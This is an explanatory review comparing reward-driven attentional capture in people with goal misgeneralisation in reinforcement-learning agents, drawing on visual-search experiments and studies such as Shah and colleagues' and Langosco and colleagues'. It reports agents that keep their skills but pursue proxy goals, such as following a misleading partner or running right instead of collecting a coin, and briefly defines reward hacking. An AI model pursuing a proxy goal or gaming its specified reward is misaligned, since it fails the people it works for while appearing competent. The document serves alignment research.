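# Reward history, attention and goal misgeneralisation in people and trained agents

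## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

People tend to keep noticing things that once brought them a reward. Someone who bought lunch for years at a stall with an orange awning may still notice orange awnings long after the stall has closed. Psychologists have reproduced this effect in the laboratory and call it value-driven capture. A stimulus draws attention because it used to come with a reward, even though looking at it no longer brings one and may interfere with what the person is doing.

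Agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, sometimes do something that looks similar. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The correct order changed with every episode, but during training a partner bot always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong route, the agent followed that one too. It still steered competently round the obstacles but was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past reward.

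One hypothesis is that reward history biases what controls a trained agent's behaviour in much the same way as it biases human attention, and that the bias remaining after circumstances change helps explain why some agents use intact skills to pursue the wrong goal. This is difficult to test, partly because psychologists and machine-learning researchers use the same names for different measurements.

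### Goals, salience and history

The eyes deliver far more information than the brain can process. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, describes selective attention as the mechanisms that pick out which inputs a person becomes aware of, remembers and acts on. Researchers usually study it through visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other items. When the target is a red vertical bar among bars that are red or vertical but not both, each added bar typically lengthens the search by 10 to 50 milliseconds.

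For decades, the standard account held that current goals and physical salience control attention. *Selection history* (Failing and Theeuwes, 2017) illustrates both with a traveller at an airport luggage carousel. The traveller keeps the shape and colour of a bag in mind and looks for bags that match, so a current goal is directing attention. Then a light flashes beside the next carousel, and the traveller glances at it without meaning to because it is physically salient. A physically salient object differs sharply from its surroundings in brightness, colour, orientation or movement. In most models, both sources of control feed a "priority map" in the brain, and attention goes next to the location with the highest activity.

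Some findings never fitted the view that goals and salience alone direct attention. *The past, present, and future of selection history* (Anderson, Kim and colleagues, 2021) traces them back to a 1959 experiment in which people noticed their own name in speech they were ignoring, though it was no louder than the other sounds. In 1977 Shiffrin and Schneider found that a letter which had long served as a search target kept capturing attention after it stopped being one. Theorists treated such results as special cases until experiments with reward made them reconsider. In 2011 Brian Anderson and colleagues showed that a colour once paired with money slowed people's search for something else, although the colour neither stood out nor mattered to the task. *Trichotomy revisited* (Anderson, 2024) explains that neither goals nor salience could account for the delay, because both should have favoured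 the target.

Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes (2012), in *Top-down versus bottom-up attentional control*, therefore proposed selection history as a third input to the priority map. Selection history is the lasting effect of what a person has attended to before, with or without reward. In a 2021 review, Anderson and colleagues set three conditions for attributing an effect to selection history. The effect must depend on past experience, it must not work through the person's goals, and an arbitrary stimulus must be able to produce it, which rules out effects specific to spiders and snakes.

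The condition about goals largely determines what counts as evidence. People who earn money for finding red things will look for red things on purpose, and Failing and Theeuwes count that as ordinary goal-directed attention. Convincing evidence has to come from situations where the money has stopped, or where looking at red puts people at a disadvantage. Even then, practice is a confound, because a person who earned money by finding red has also practised finding red a great deal, and practice alone leaves a bias. Experimenters deal with this by comparing former targets that earned different amounts, or by using the reward-signalling colour only on items that were never targets.

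Not everyone accepts a third category. Egeth (2018), in *Comment on Theeuwes's Characterization of Visual Selection*, holds that "top-down" control is broad enough to include history, and asks how long it will be before someone adds a fourth category. Gaspelin and Luck (2018), in *"Top-down" Does Not Mean "Voluntary"*, think much of the disagreement is about terminology, since many psychologists already use "top-down" for any influence of learning or expectation. Anderson now proposes a single mechanism in which goals and history are both forms of memory. None of these critics denies that past experience biases attention, and the comparison with trained agents depends only on that point.

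### How reward trains an agent

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen. Its policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, selects an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview by Kevin Murphy, states the aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's internal numbers, or parameters.

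One of the simplest update rules, which *Learning to Transcribe by Ear* (2018) applies to a musical agent, can be written as

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, θ is the network's parameters, G is the return (the total reward that followed the action), and α is a small step size. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. A large return therefore makes the action much more probable in that situation, a small positive return makes it slightly more probable, and a negative return makes it less probable. Most of the agents in the goal-misgeneralisation experiments learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a related but more elaborate rule that keeps each update from changing the policy too much.

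The idea has precedents in psychology: Thorndike's law of effect, from 1911, holds that responses that bring reward grow stronger, and Pavlov later observed that animals come to orient towards stimuli that predict reward. But the update rule has no separate term for attention. When it reinforces an action, whatever in the observation helped produce that action also gains influence, whether or not it had anything to do with the reward.

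### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Throughout the sphere-visiting agent's training, "go to the next correct sphere" and "go where the partner goes" required the same movements and earned the same reward, so reward could not favour either. Following the partner was a proxy goal, meaning one that earns as much reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. According to Shah and colleagues, which of the two goals a network learns then depends on its inductive biases (the kinds of solution that its design makes easier to learn) and on chance, such as the random initial values of its parameters.

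Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not later. In their best-known example, the coin an agent should collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal does, or when it yields reward more often along the way.

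The two goals need not overlap completely in training. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues built, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing but destroyed any monster that ran into them. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. When it was then given episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The training rewards distinguished the two goals, since apples had brought reward and shields never had, but preferring shields did well enough in short episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, hardly differed from one trained on the full 200. The case also complicates a simple notion of reward history, because shields were valuable for the losses they prevented.

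Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation formally by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour. A trajectory τ is the record of what the agent saw and did in the new environment. The probability of that record is p_agt(τ) if it came from an agent optimising some reward function, and p_dev(τ) if it came from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing in particular. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average and the agent earns little of the intended reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition does not specify how low the reward must be. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Without that requirement, an agent that had lost the ability to do the right thing could count as having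 the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from both loss of skill and a badly specified reward. The sphere agent showed loss of skill when the researchers turned its view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When a reward is badly specified, the agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote but poorly on the one they meant. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. It doesn't describe the sphere agent, whose reward was correct throughout.

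An agent that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one with no skill. In the sphere world, an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while the one that followed the bad guide scored well below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans ahead and the part of it that evaluates outcomes is biased, a more accurate model of the world lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

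### What "attention" and "salience" refer to

In *No One Knows What Attention Is* (2019), Hommel and colleagues criticise psychologists for using the word "attention" for many different phenomena. Machine learning researchers use it for several more.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and reaction time, in people | Where the eyes go first, or how far an irrelevant item slows the search for a target | Attention can shift while the eyes stay still, and a delay is indirect evidence |
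| Attention weights | The shares, summing to one, with which an attention layer in a network mixes its inputs | Whether an input with a large share affected the output |
| Feature reliance | How much an agent's output changes when someone changes one feature of its input | How the agent came to depend on that feature |
| Saliency map | An estimate of how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output | Whether the policy really uses the highlighted part |
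| Feature strength | How readily a network comes to value a feature because of its architecture and inputs | What reward has added |

Saliency maps cause the most trouble because they look like pictures of where an agent is looking. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, some alter pixels and watch the output, and others pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the results can vary with the method and with the size, colour and edges of the objects on screen. A map alone cannot establish that the policy uses what the map highlights, so they pair maps with tests of behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collects claims that researchers had read off such maps, including one that a program playing Breakout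 regarded shooting the ball through a tunnel as a good strategy. According to Beylier and colleagues, only 7% of such claims had been backed by an experiment.

"Salience" is just as ambiguous. Psychologists call a red shape among grey ones salient regardless of its reward history. When *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) reports that training makes reward-associated objects "more salient" to game-playing agents, it means that they take up more of the saliency map, which is closer to value-driven capture than to physical salience. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use "saliency" for how fast a network comes to value a feature. Among their maze agents, the cross shape was the strongest feature in this sense and the colour black the weakest. Feature strength of this kind is the main alternative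 to reward history as an explanation of behaviour. An agent may head for crosses in an unfamiliar maze because crosses were often rewarded in training, or because networks of its type learn shapes easily. Only a comparison between agents with different training can distinguish these explanations.

### Acquisition, persistence and steering

The hypothesis breaks down into three claims, and evidence for one of them is often silent on the others.

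Acquisition is the claim that reward changes what controls behaviour. The claim would be false for people if two colours that were equally conspicuous and equally often the target drew attention equally even though one had earned more reward. It would be false for agents if their reliance on each feature did not depend on which feature had led to reward. Testing agents also requires an untrained network for comparison, because *Machine versus Human Attention* found that the saliency maps of untrained networks already correlate positively with where people look. A sensible-looking map at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that reward produced it.

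The persistence claim is that the change outlasts the reward. Psychologists test this by extinction: they keep showing the stimulus, stop the payments and see whether the response weakens. If the bias vanished as soon as people had the chance to learn that the payments were over, that would count against persistence. Researchers rarely run the equivalent test on agents. Langosco and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, mostly put a finished agent into the new environment with no further training. Because the agent is no longer learning, its old tendencies are bound to survive. A fairer test would move the reward, continue training, and compare the result with an agent that had never been rewarded for the old feature. The persistence claim would fail if the two agents ended up alike.

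Shah and colleagues report one agent that never stopped learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping more was always better. Once it became skilled, in most runs it cleared the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. This resembles a habit that persists after it stops being useful, but the shortage of trees could explain the delay equally well, because it left the agent few chances to learn better.

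The strongest claim, steering, is that what is left over directs the agent to a wrong goal. A person distracted by a previously rewarded colour keeps the right goal and loses only a fraction of a second before finding the target. The sphere agent's whole route, by contrast, depended on its partner. Value-driven capture, however reliable, is therefore evidence for acquisition and persistence but not for steering. The steering claim would fail if an agent previously rewarded for some feature hesitated near it but still completed the intended task. It would also fail if agents without that history went wrong just as often, because the strength of the feature would then be the better explanation.

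The human results closest to goal misgeneralisation concern what people choose to look for. *The Attention Habit II* (Anderson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which every display held two targets of different colours and participants could report either one. The mix of other items made one colour quicker to search through. People tended to choose the colour that had once earned them a reward, even when it was the slower choice. Most tended to avoid a colour that had once come with electric shocks, whereas involuntary capture draws attention towards both. This contrast suggests that past experience affected what people chose to look for, rather than only distracting them. Either target was a correct answer, though, so participants were still doing the task they had been set, only less efficiently, whereas the sphere agent had stopped doing its task altogether.

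## Colours that once earned money still distract people

Much of the evidence for value-driven capture comes from a single two-phase design. In the training phase, people earn money by finding targets of particular colours. In the test phase, the payments stop, the task changes, and the old colours appear only on items people should ignore. If those items still slow people down, some effect of training has carried over. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) introduced the design in *Value-driven attentional capture*, and most later studies keep its details, including those by researchers who dispute what it measures.

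### The 2011 experiments

Twenty-six people from the Johns Hopkins University community took part in the main experiment. On each training trial, they saw a ring of six circles in different colours. The target was the only red or green circle, and it contained a short vertical or horizontal line. Participants had 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched the line. A correct answer earned money, and the screen showed the amount and the running total. For half the participants, red paid 5 cents on 80% of correct trials and 1 cent on the rest, while green paid 1 cent on 80% and 5 cents on the rest. For the other half, these amounts were reversed, so green was the high-paying colour. On average, a correct answer earned 4.2 cents for the high-paying colour and 1.8 cents for the low-paying one. The experimenters did not tell participants that the colours paid differently, but participants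 had 1,008 trials in which to learn this. Either colour could contain either line, so the amount depended on the colour and not on which key people pressed.

The test phase had 480 trials, none of which paid money. Participants now looked for the odd shape out, a circle among diamonds or a diamond among circles, and reported the line inside it. All six shapes differed in colour, so no colour stood out. On half the trials, one of the five non-targets was red or green. The target was never either colour, and the experimenters told participants to ignore colour.

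Responses were nonetheless slower when an old colour was on the screen. Another 24 people did a shorter version, with 240 trials in each phase and payments of 2 and 10 cents, and showed almost the same delays. These are the average response times at test, in milliseconds:

| Training | Participants | No old colour | Low-paying colour present | High-paying colour present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials, paying 1 or 5 cents | 26 | 665 | 673 | 681 |
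| 240 trials, paying 2 or 10 cents | 24 | 667 | 675 | 682 |
| The same 240 trials, 4 to 21 days earlier | 19 of the 24 | 614 | 624 | 630 |

The 16-millisecond delay was only about 2% of the response time, but it seems to have occurred regularly. Even the fastest quarter of responses were slower when the high-paying colour was present, which would be unlikely if the colour had captured attention only occasionally. Error rates hardly differed, so people were not taking longer to be more accurate.

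Anderson and colleagues tested whether the delay came from a shift of attention or from a display being harder to process when it contained a valuable colour. They used the fact that people are slow to return their attention to a place it has just left. They looked at trials that had no previously rewarded colour but came straight after a trial with the high-paying one. Responses took 66 milliseconds longer when the target appeared where the high-paying colour had just been than when it appeared elsewhere, so attention had evidently gone to the coloured item and then left it.

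In both experiments, people who could hold fewer coloured squares in mind during a separate memory task showed more capture. The correlation between memory capacity and capture was about −0.47. Impulsive people also showed more capture, but only after the long training.

Two control groups addressed simpler explanations. Eight people who took the test without training were about equally fast whether red, green or neither colour was present, so the two colours were not especially conspicuous. Ten others completed all 1,008 training trials for a flat $25, learning after each trial whether they were right but earning nothing for correct answers. At test they averaged 602 milliseconds with no old colour, 606 with red and 593 with green, differences that chance could easily explain. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the paid participants had not simply kept looking for red and green. Critics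 later focused on this inference, which rests on ten people.

The same researchers published a variant that year, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), whose figures are easy to confuse with these. Every shape in the test display was white except for one red or green distractor on half the trials, so the previously rewarded colour also stood out physically. Eighteen participants took an average of 655 milliseconds to respond without a coloured distractor, 710 with the low-paying colour and 728 with the high-paying one. Much of the 73-millisecond delay with the high-paying colour comes from physical salience, since a lone coloured shape among white ones distracts people whatever its history. The 18-millisecond difference between the two colours is the clearest estimate of the effect of reward.

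### How long the effect lasts

The 19 people who came back after 4 to 21 days had received no further training and had already completed 240 unpaid test trials in their first session, but the high-paying colour still slowed them by 16 milliseconds. In a later study, Anderson and Yantis (2013) found capture as long as nine months after training, with no payments in between, according to Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht (2023) in *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task-dependent*.

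Those intervals show that the bias lasts, but not how well it resists new learning, because someone who never does the task again has little chance to discover that red no longer earns money. The experiment with white shapes provides a test of extinction. Over four blocks of 120 unpaid trials, the gap between the high-paying and low-paying colours steadily closed. In an unpaid comparison group, the slowing caused by coloured distractors did not decline, so the gap did not close merely because participants got better at ignoring lone coloured shapes.

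Most other experiments had found no significant decline in distraction over several hundred trials. Milner and colleagues thought this odd, because learned responses to reward normally weaken once the reward stops, and they suspected that the experiments' design was responsible. Of the 22 earlier studies they tabulated, 16 had three features in common: the previously rewarded colour was irrelevant at test, the target stood out physically, and some trials did not contain the old colour. The researchers ran five experiments that combined these features in different ways.

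In training, one colour earned people 5 cents on most trials and the other never earned them anything. They were tested exactly a week later. In the first four experiments, these colours appeared twice as often in the test as in training, and neither earned money. Milner and colleagues counted an effect as value-driven capture only if the paid and unpaid colours differed in how much they distracted people. People had searched for both colours equally often in training, so practice at searching could not explain such a difference.

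When red and blue remained the targets at test, the 20 participants found the formerly paid colour faster. This advantage shrank over 1,600 unpaid trials but remained in the last 100, with a Bayes factor of 86 (the data were 86 times more likely if there was a real difference than if there was none). This is good evidence that a reward effect can last, but not that it is involuntary, because participants still had good reason to look for both colours.

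The effect disappeared when participants searched for two new colours and the old colours became distractors. Neither the original group of 22 nor a second group of 19 showed clear attentional capture. There was also no overall capture when the target was an odd shape, as in the 2011 experiments, and every display contained an old colour. The same was true when the targets were coloured and only half the displays contained an old colour. An irrelevant colour captured attention only in the fifth experiment, which used a conspicuous target and included displays without the old colours, and this capture died out.

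Milner and colleagues suggest two reasons why the combination might matter. People looking for whatever stands out may be more easily distracted by anything else with high priority, and people are worse at ignoring rare distractors. A conspicuous target can't be necessary, because two of the same researchers had earlier found capture when people searched for letters among numbers. Milner and colleagues' groups were also small for an effect of this size, with 17 to 22 people in each of the first four experiments after exclusions. Some of their null results are positive evidence that reward made no difference, but others are close to uninformative.

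Even so, the results make it hard to describe capture as permanent or automatic in every setting. They are compatible with the nine-month finding if the bias fades mainly when people see the colour without earning money for it, and only slowly, or not at all, with time alone.

### Was it the money or the searching?

Red and green had earned participants money, but participants had also spent up to 1,008 trials looking for those colours, so selection history alone might explain the delay. Two comparisons can separate the explanations. Researchers can train one group with money and another without it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the paid group is more distracted at test. Or they can have each participant search for two colours equally often and see whether the colour that earned more money is more distracting.

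Comparing a high-paying colour with a low-paying one is a stricter test than comparing groups, because money might make a whole group more alert or motivated, whereas the same person sees both colours. But it is also less sensitive. The low-paying colour was rewarded too, so if people treat 2 cents and 10 cents as much the same, the comparison could miss a large effect of reward. A difference between the colours is therefore strong evidence for an effect of reward, but the lack of a difference is weaker evidence against one.

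Sha and Jiang (2015), in *Components of reward-driven attentional capture*, argued that the 2011 evidence was weak because the unpaid control had only ten participants and the original report did not directly compare the high-paying and low-paying colours in a statistical test. They first had 24 students search for two target colours over 768 trials with no monetary reward. When the students returned the next day to search for odd shapes, the old target colours slowed them down, so searching alone had been enough to produce capture.

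Sha and Jiang then added points that participants could convert into cash. For 24 people, one colour usually earned 10 points and the other usually 1. For another 24, one colour always earned 10 and the other nothing. During training, participants found the better-paying colour faster, a difference detectable within the first 48 trials. At test, both old colours slowed people, but the better-paying one was no more distracting. The two colours differed by 2 milliseconds in one group and 7.5 in the other, and chance could easily explain either difference. The 48 paid participants also did not show reliably more capture than the 24 unpaid ones. Sha and Jiang concluded that the capture came largely from the colours' past as targets.

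Anderson and Halpern (2017), in *On the value-dependence of value-driven attentional capture*, accepted both comparisons as fair tests and repeated the short version of the 2011 experiment with 40 people. Average response times were 688 milliseconds with no old target colour, 689 with the low-paying colour and 698 with the high-paying one. The 9-millisecond difference between the two colours was statistically significant (p = 0.027). Another 40 people did the same training without money and showed no capture. They averaged 674 milliseconds without an old target colour and 673 with one. The high-paying colour's effect on the paid group was significantly larger than an old target colour's effect on the unpaid group.

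A further 40 people did a test even better suited to detecting capture without reward. They searched for one colour for 300 unpaid trials, then for a different colour in almost identical displays. The old colour's presence made no measurable difference, although anyone slow to update their goal would have kept attending to it.

Anderson and Halpern also supplied the missing analysis of the 2011 data. When they combined the two paid experiments, the high-paying colour slowed people significantly more than the low-paying one did (p = 0.034). It also slowed them more than the old target colours had slowed the unpaid group.

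This answers the objection that reward made no difference, though not conclusively. Anderson and Halpern calculated that an experiment with 40 people has only a 55% chance of detecting a real difference between the effects of high and low pay, so Sha and Jiang could have missed a true effect of money. The same calculation is a reason not to rely heavily on any single positive result, especially one with a p-value close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison between paid and unpaid training has a better chance of detecting a real difference, about 85%, but here the paid group came from Johns Hopkins and the unpaid group from Texas A&M. Other differences between the two sets of students could have contributed to the result.

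Chance could have hidden an effect of payment from Sha and Jiang, but that wouldn't explain why searching alone made the old target colours distracting in their laboratory and not in Anderson and Halpern's. Sha and Jiang's unpaid participants trained for 768 trials instead of 240, slept before the test, and, whenever they made a mistake, heard a computer voice telling them to be accurate. Anderson and Halpern suggest that any of these differences could have strengthened the memory of the old targets. Long training alone can't explain the result, because the ten unpaid participants in 2011 had done 1,008 trials. So had another 18 in the experiment with white shapes, and a colour they had searched for distracted them no more than one they had never searched for (634 against 632 milliseconds). However, lone coloured shapes distract people so much in that task that a small effect of searching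 might have been hidden.

Participants in the replication also earned more, around $13, whereas Sha and Jiang's could add only $2 to $4 to an hourly wage or course credit. Anderson and Halpern wonder whether rewards must pass some minimum to produce a reliable bias, but more recent evidence makes this less persuasive. *Distraction driven by reward history* (2026) reports that associations between colours and reward carried over to a new task even though only about 18% of participants in one experiment received any money. Results were similar in another experiment, where participants got feedback that they were supporting an anti-pollution group. Time pressure may matter more. Anderson and Halpern ended each test trial after 1.2 seconds, whereas Sha and Jiang left the display up until the participant answered, and other research finds that capture occurs mostly in fast responses.

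A larger study by different researchers also supports reward as the explanation. In *Reward history but not search history explains value-driven attentional capture*, Marchner and Preuschhof (2018) trained 84 adults with colours that came with 10 cents, 2 cents or nothing, and later used the colours as distractors. The colours that had signalled value affected attention throughout the test, and the researchers concluded that a history of searching for targets could not explain their findings.

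Their title is too strong as a general rule, though. Sha and Jiang's unpaid participants did show capture, and so did those in a 2013 study by Wang, Yu and Zhou, which found more capture after paid training. Other features of training may also contribute. Massa, Crotty and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture*, found that the amount of capture also depends on how reliably a colour identifies the target.

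Searching for a colour can probably leave an attentional bias towards it under some conditions, and reward probably adds to that bias. In their 2025 review, Anderson and colleagues count both as established influences and cite Sha and Jiang's experiment as part of the evidence that former targets attract attention. The effect attributable to the amount of money is small, roughly 8 or 9 milliseconds in the experiments with inconspicuous distractors. Experiments in which the colour that signals reward never belongs to a target provide stronger evidence that reward can bias attention even when people haven't searched for that colour.

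### Acquisition, persistence and the goal people were given

The difference between high-paying and low-paying colours is direct evidence for acquisition, but its timing is odd. During training, Anderson and Halpern's participants took 568 milliseconds to respond to high-paying targets and 564 to respond to low-paying ones, which is no real difference. The effect of pay emerged only after the payments had stopped. Reward may have made little difference in training because people find a coloured target so quickly that they have little room to speed up. Sha and Jiang's experiment found the opposite pattern, with a clear effect of pay in training and none at test.

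The reversal shows a limitation of testing only after the money has gone. A positive result is evidence that reward changed attention and that the change lasted, but a null result could mean either that attention never changed or that the change faded. Sha and Jiang's training data suggest that it faded, since money clearly affected participants' search while it was on offer. Deliberately looking for the better-paying colour does not seem to explain that effect, because only 26 of the 48 participants could say afterwards which colour had paid more, and the effect did not depend on whether they knew.

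How long the bias lasts depends on what happens after training. It can apparently last through months away from the laboratory if nothing contradicts what people learned, but it sometimes weakens within a session if they repeatedly see the colour without reward, a process called extinction. Testing a trained agent with further learning turned off is more like the months away than like extinction, so a bias that persists in such a test might still weaken if the agent kept learning without that reward.

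None of these experiments tests steering, but Sha and Jiang's displays allow a rough check on whether people had kept their old goal. Every shape at test contained a vertical or horizontal line, so anyone who still treated the old colour as the target would have reported the line in the wrong shape and been right only about half the time. Accuracy was almost the same whether the high-paying colour was present or there was no old colour. It was 92.5% and 93.2% respectively in the group that had earned 10 points or 1, and 86.9% and 88.4% in the group that had earned 10 points or nothing.

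The participants were therefore pursuing the new goal, only slightly more slowly. But the experimenters had told them what that goal was and that colour no longer mattered. When the sphere-visiting agent's partner became misleading, the agent had no instructions, only the penalties to go by. An experiment that tested steering in people would have to change what earned the reward without telling them, and leave them to work out the new goal themselves.

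## Distractors that signal reward hold attention even when looking costs money

In the experiments with red and green circles, people had earned their money by finding those colours, so payment might have strengthened a habit of looking for red without making red itself more attractive. In *When goals conflict with values*, Le Pelley, Pearson and colleagues (2015) designed a task that rules out this explanation. A colour showed people how much they could earn, but it never appeared on the target, and attending to it reduced their earnings. The colour that signalled large rewards still distracted them more than the one that signalled small rewards.

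### A colour that announces the payment

Many later experiments use a task similar to the one in *Attentional capture by Pavlovian reward-signalling distractors in visual search* (Watson, Pearson and colleagues, 2019). Each display is a ring of five circles and a diamond. Participants find the diamond and press one of two keys to report whether the line inside it is horizontal or vertical. In 20 of every 24 displays, one of the circles is coloured and everything else is grey. A correct answer earns a tenth of a point for every millisecond under one second if that circle is, say, orange, and ten times as much if it is blue. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one would have earned.

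The diamond is never coloured, so the coloured circle can't help anyone find it. Time spent on the circle lowers the payment, and each lost millisecond costs ten times as much when the circle is blue. The best strategy is to ignore colour, especially blue.

Distractors that signal a larger reward slow people down even when slower responses earn them less. In *On the reliability of value-modulated attentional capture*, Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2024) ran the task online with 182 students. While rewards were available, responses took an average of 665 milliseconds when every shape was grey, 699 with a distractor in the low-reward colour and 713 with one in the high-reward colour. Much of the 34-millisecond delay with the low-reward colour reflects physical salience. The further 14 milliseconds with the high-reward colour are due to reward, because the experimenters chose at random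 which colour would signal the larger payment. This gap became detectable after about three blocks of 24 trials and kept growing, as a learned effect should. At these speeds, the extra 14 milliseconds reduced earnings on a typical high-reward trial by about 14 points from a possible 301, or roughly 5%.

In another version, people earn the reward by looking straight at the diamond, and they get nothing for that trial if they look at the coloured circle first. Le Pelley and colleagues found that the high-reward colour drew people's eyes more than the low-reward colour, so people forfeited large rewards more often than small ones. Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024) report in *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* that the bias is strongest in the fastest eye movements. These begin about 200 milliseconds after the shapes appear, which leaves little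 time for a deliberate decision.

The high-reward colour drew people's eyes even when they knew that looking would cancel the reward, and in other experiments even when they tried not to look, according to studies cited by Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026) in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*. People can sometimes suppress a conspicuous distractor if they know exactly what their target looks like. Pearson, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Overt attentional capture by reward-related stimuli overcomes inhibitory suppression*, found that this worked for a colour signalling a low reward but not for one signalling a high reward.

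The eye-movement version is also harder to explain as a trained response. In the key-press task, a glance at the blue circle still comes just before a large payment, even if the payment is slightly smaller than it might have been, so simple reinforcement could strengthen the glance. In the eye-movement version, looking cancels the payment, so no reward ever follows a glance, though one could still follow a shift of attention that the eye tracker doesn't detect because the eyes stay still.

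The two colours were equally conspicuous on average, and neither was ever a target. The difference between them is therefore strong evidence for acquisition.

### After the rewards stop

The blue circle shows that a large payment is available, so people might look at it on purpose to get that information, even though it doesn't help them find the diamond. Watson and colleagues tested this possibility by stopping the rewards.

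The experimenters could not pay their 263 participants, who were taking part in a university class, so the first 288 trials earned points that unlocked on-screen medals. The experimenters then told participants that there were no more points to win or lose, checked that everyone had understood, and ran another 48 trials. Anyone who had been checking the colour for information no longer had a reason to.

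In a 2024 experiment, Garre-Frutos and colleagues extended the unrewarded phase to 288 trials. The former high-reward colour appeared 120 times without bringing any points, but it continued to slow people down. The gap in response times between the colours averaged 12 milliseconds, compared with 14 while rewards were available, and did not reliably decline. The data were about nine times more likely if the effect had stayed the same than if it had changed. In the last 48 trials the gap was still about 10 milliseconds, but that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 18.8), so the researchers could have missed some weakening.

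These results support persistence and agree with most earlier experiments on former targets. Milner and colleagues found that irrelevant colours captured attention rarely and briefly, but they tested people a week after training, whereas participants here went straight from training to testing. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the delay may not explain the different results.

Habit could also explain the results of both experiments. The instructions told participants which reward each colour signalled, so they might have started by checking the colour deliberately and kept doing so after the information became useless.

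### Sign-tracking and incentive salience

Watson and colleagues favour incentive salience as the explanation, the idea that a signal of reward becomes attractive in its own right. If so, the signal can draw attention whether or not attending to it is useful.

The idea draws heavily on experiments with rats. In a typical experiment, a lever slides into the cage and food then arrives in a tray somewhere else, whether or not the rat presses the lever. Some rats, called goal-trackers, learn to go to the tray when the lever appears. Others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever itself and touch or gnaw it. Both kinds of rat have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers treat it as worth approaching.

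Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seems especially important for sign-tracking. In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues measured its release in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, while rats learned this kind of task. The rats came from two lines, one bred to move around a lot in an unfamiliar place and the other to move little. The more active line tended to be sign-trackers and the less active line goal-trackers. As training went on, the sign-trackers' burst of dopamine shifted from the food to the lever. The goal-trackers showed no such shift, although they learned to expect the food just as reliably.

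During training, the researchers also gave some rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, then tested them without it. The goal-trackers had learned to go to the tray despite the drug, but the sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever. A rat can apparently learn what a signal predicts without the dopamine response that makes the signal attractive.

Watson and colleagues suggest that the coloured circle affects people much as the lever affects sign-trackers. People only need to look for the diamond and rats only need to go to the tray, but the signal of reward attracts both. This comparison rests on behaviour, since these visual-search experiments did not measure dopamine, and a slightly slower key press is much weaker evidence of attraction than a rat chewing a lever.

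Researchers are interested in the parallel partly because sign-tracking in animals is associated with compulsive behaviour and vulnerability to addiction. Watson and colleagues cite studies in which high-reward colours captured attention more in people with more compulsive or addiction-related symptoms. Such findings depend on measuring individuals consistently, which response times do poorly. Garre-Frutos and colleagues (2024) describe two studies that each measured capture twice in the same people. The response-time scores from the two occasions correlated at only 0.09 and 0.12, so people who were unusually distractible on one occasion were hardly more likely than others to be so on the next. One of the studies also measured eye movements, which were far more consistent, with a correlation of 0.80.

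Consistency within a single session is better but depends heavily on how researchers process the data. Garre-Frutos and colleagues repeatedly split each person's trials in half at random and compared the scores from the two halves. They did this for 288 combinations of processing choices, such as how many blocks to include and which unusually slow responses to discard. In the rewarded phase, reliability estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85, with a median of 0.59. Only about a third reached 0.7, a common minimum for comparing individuals. Many studies use only the last few blocks because the effect is largest there, but scores based on so few trials are the least consistent. Averaging over 182 people can establish that capture occurs, but one person's score may still be a poor measure of how distractible that person is.

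### When the reward changes in value

A signal that has become attractive in its own right may stay attractive after the reward it predicts loses its value. Earlier experiments tested this by letting people eat or drink the reward until they no longer wanted it, with mixed results. Le and colleagues point out that looking at the signal carried no particular penalty in those experiments, so people might have chosen to look at it.

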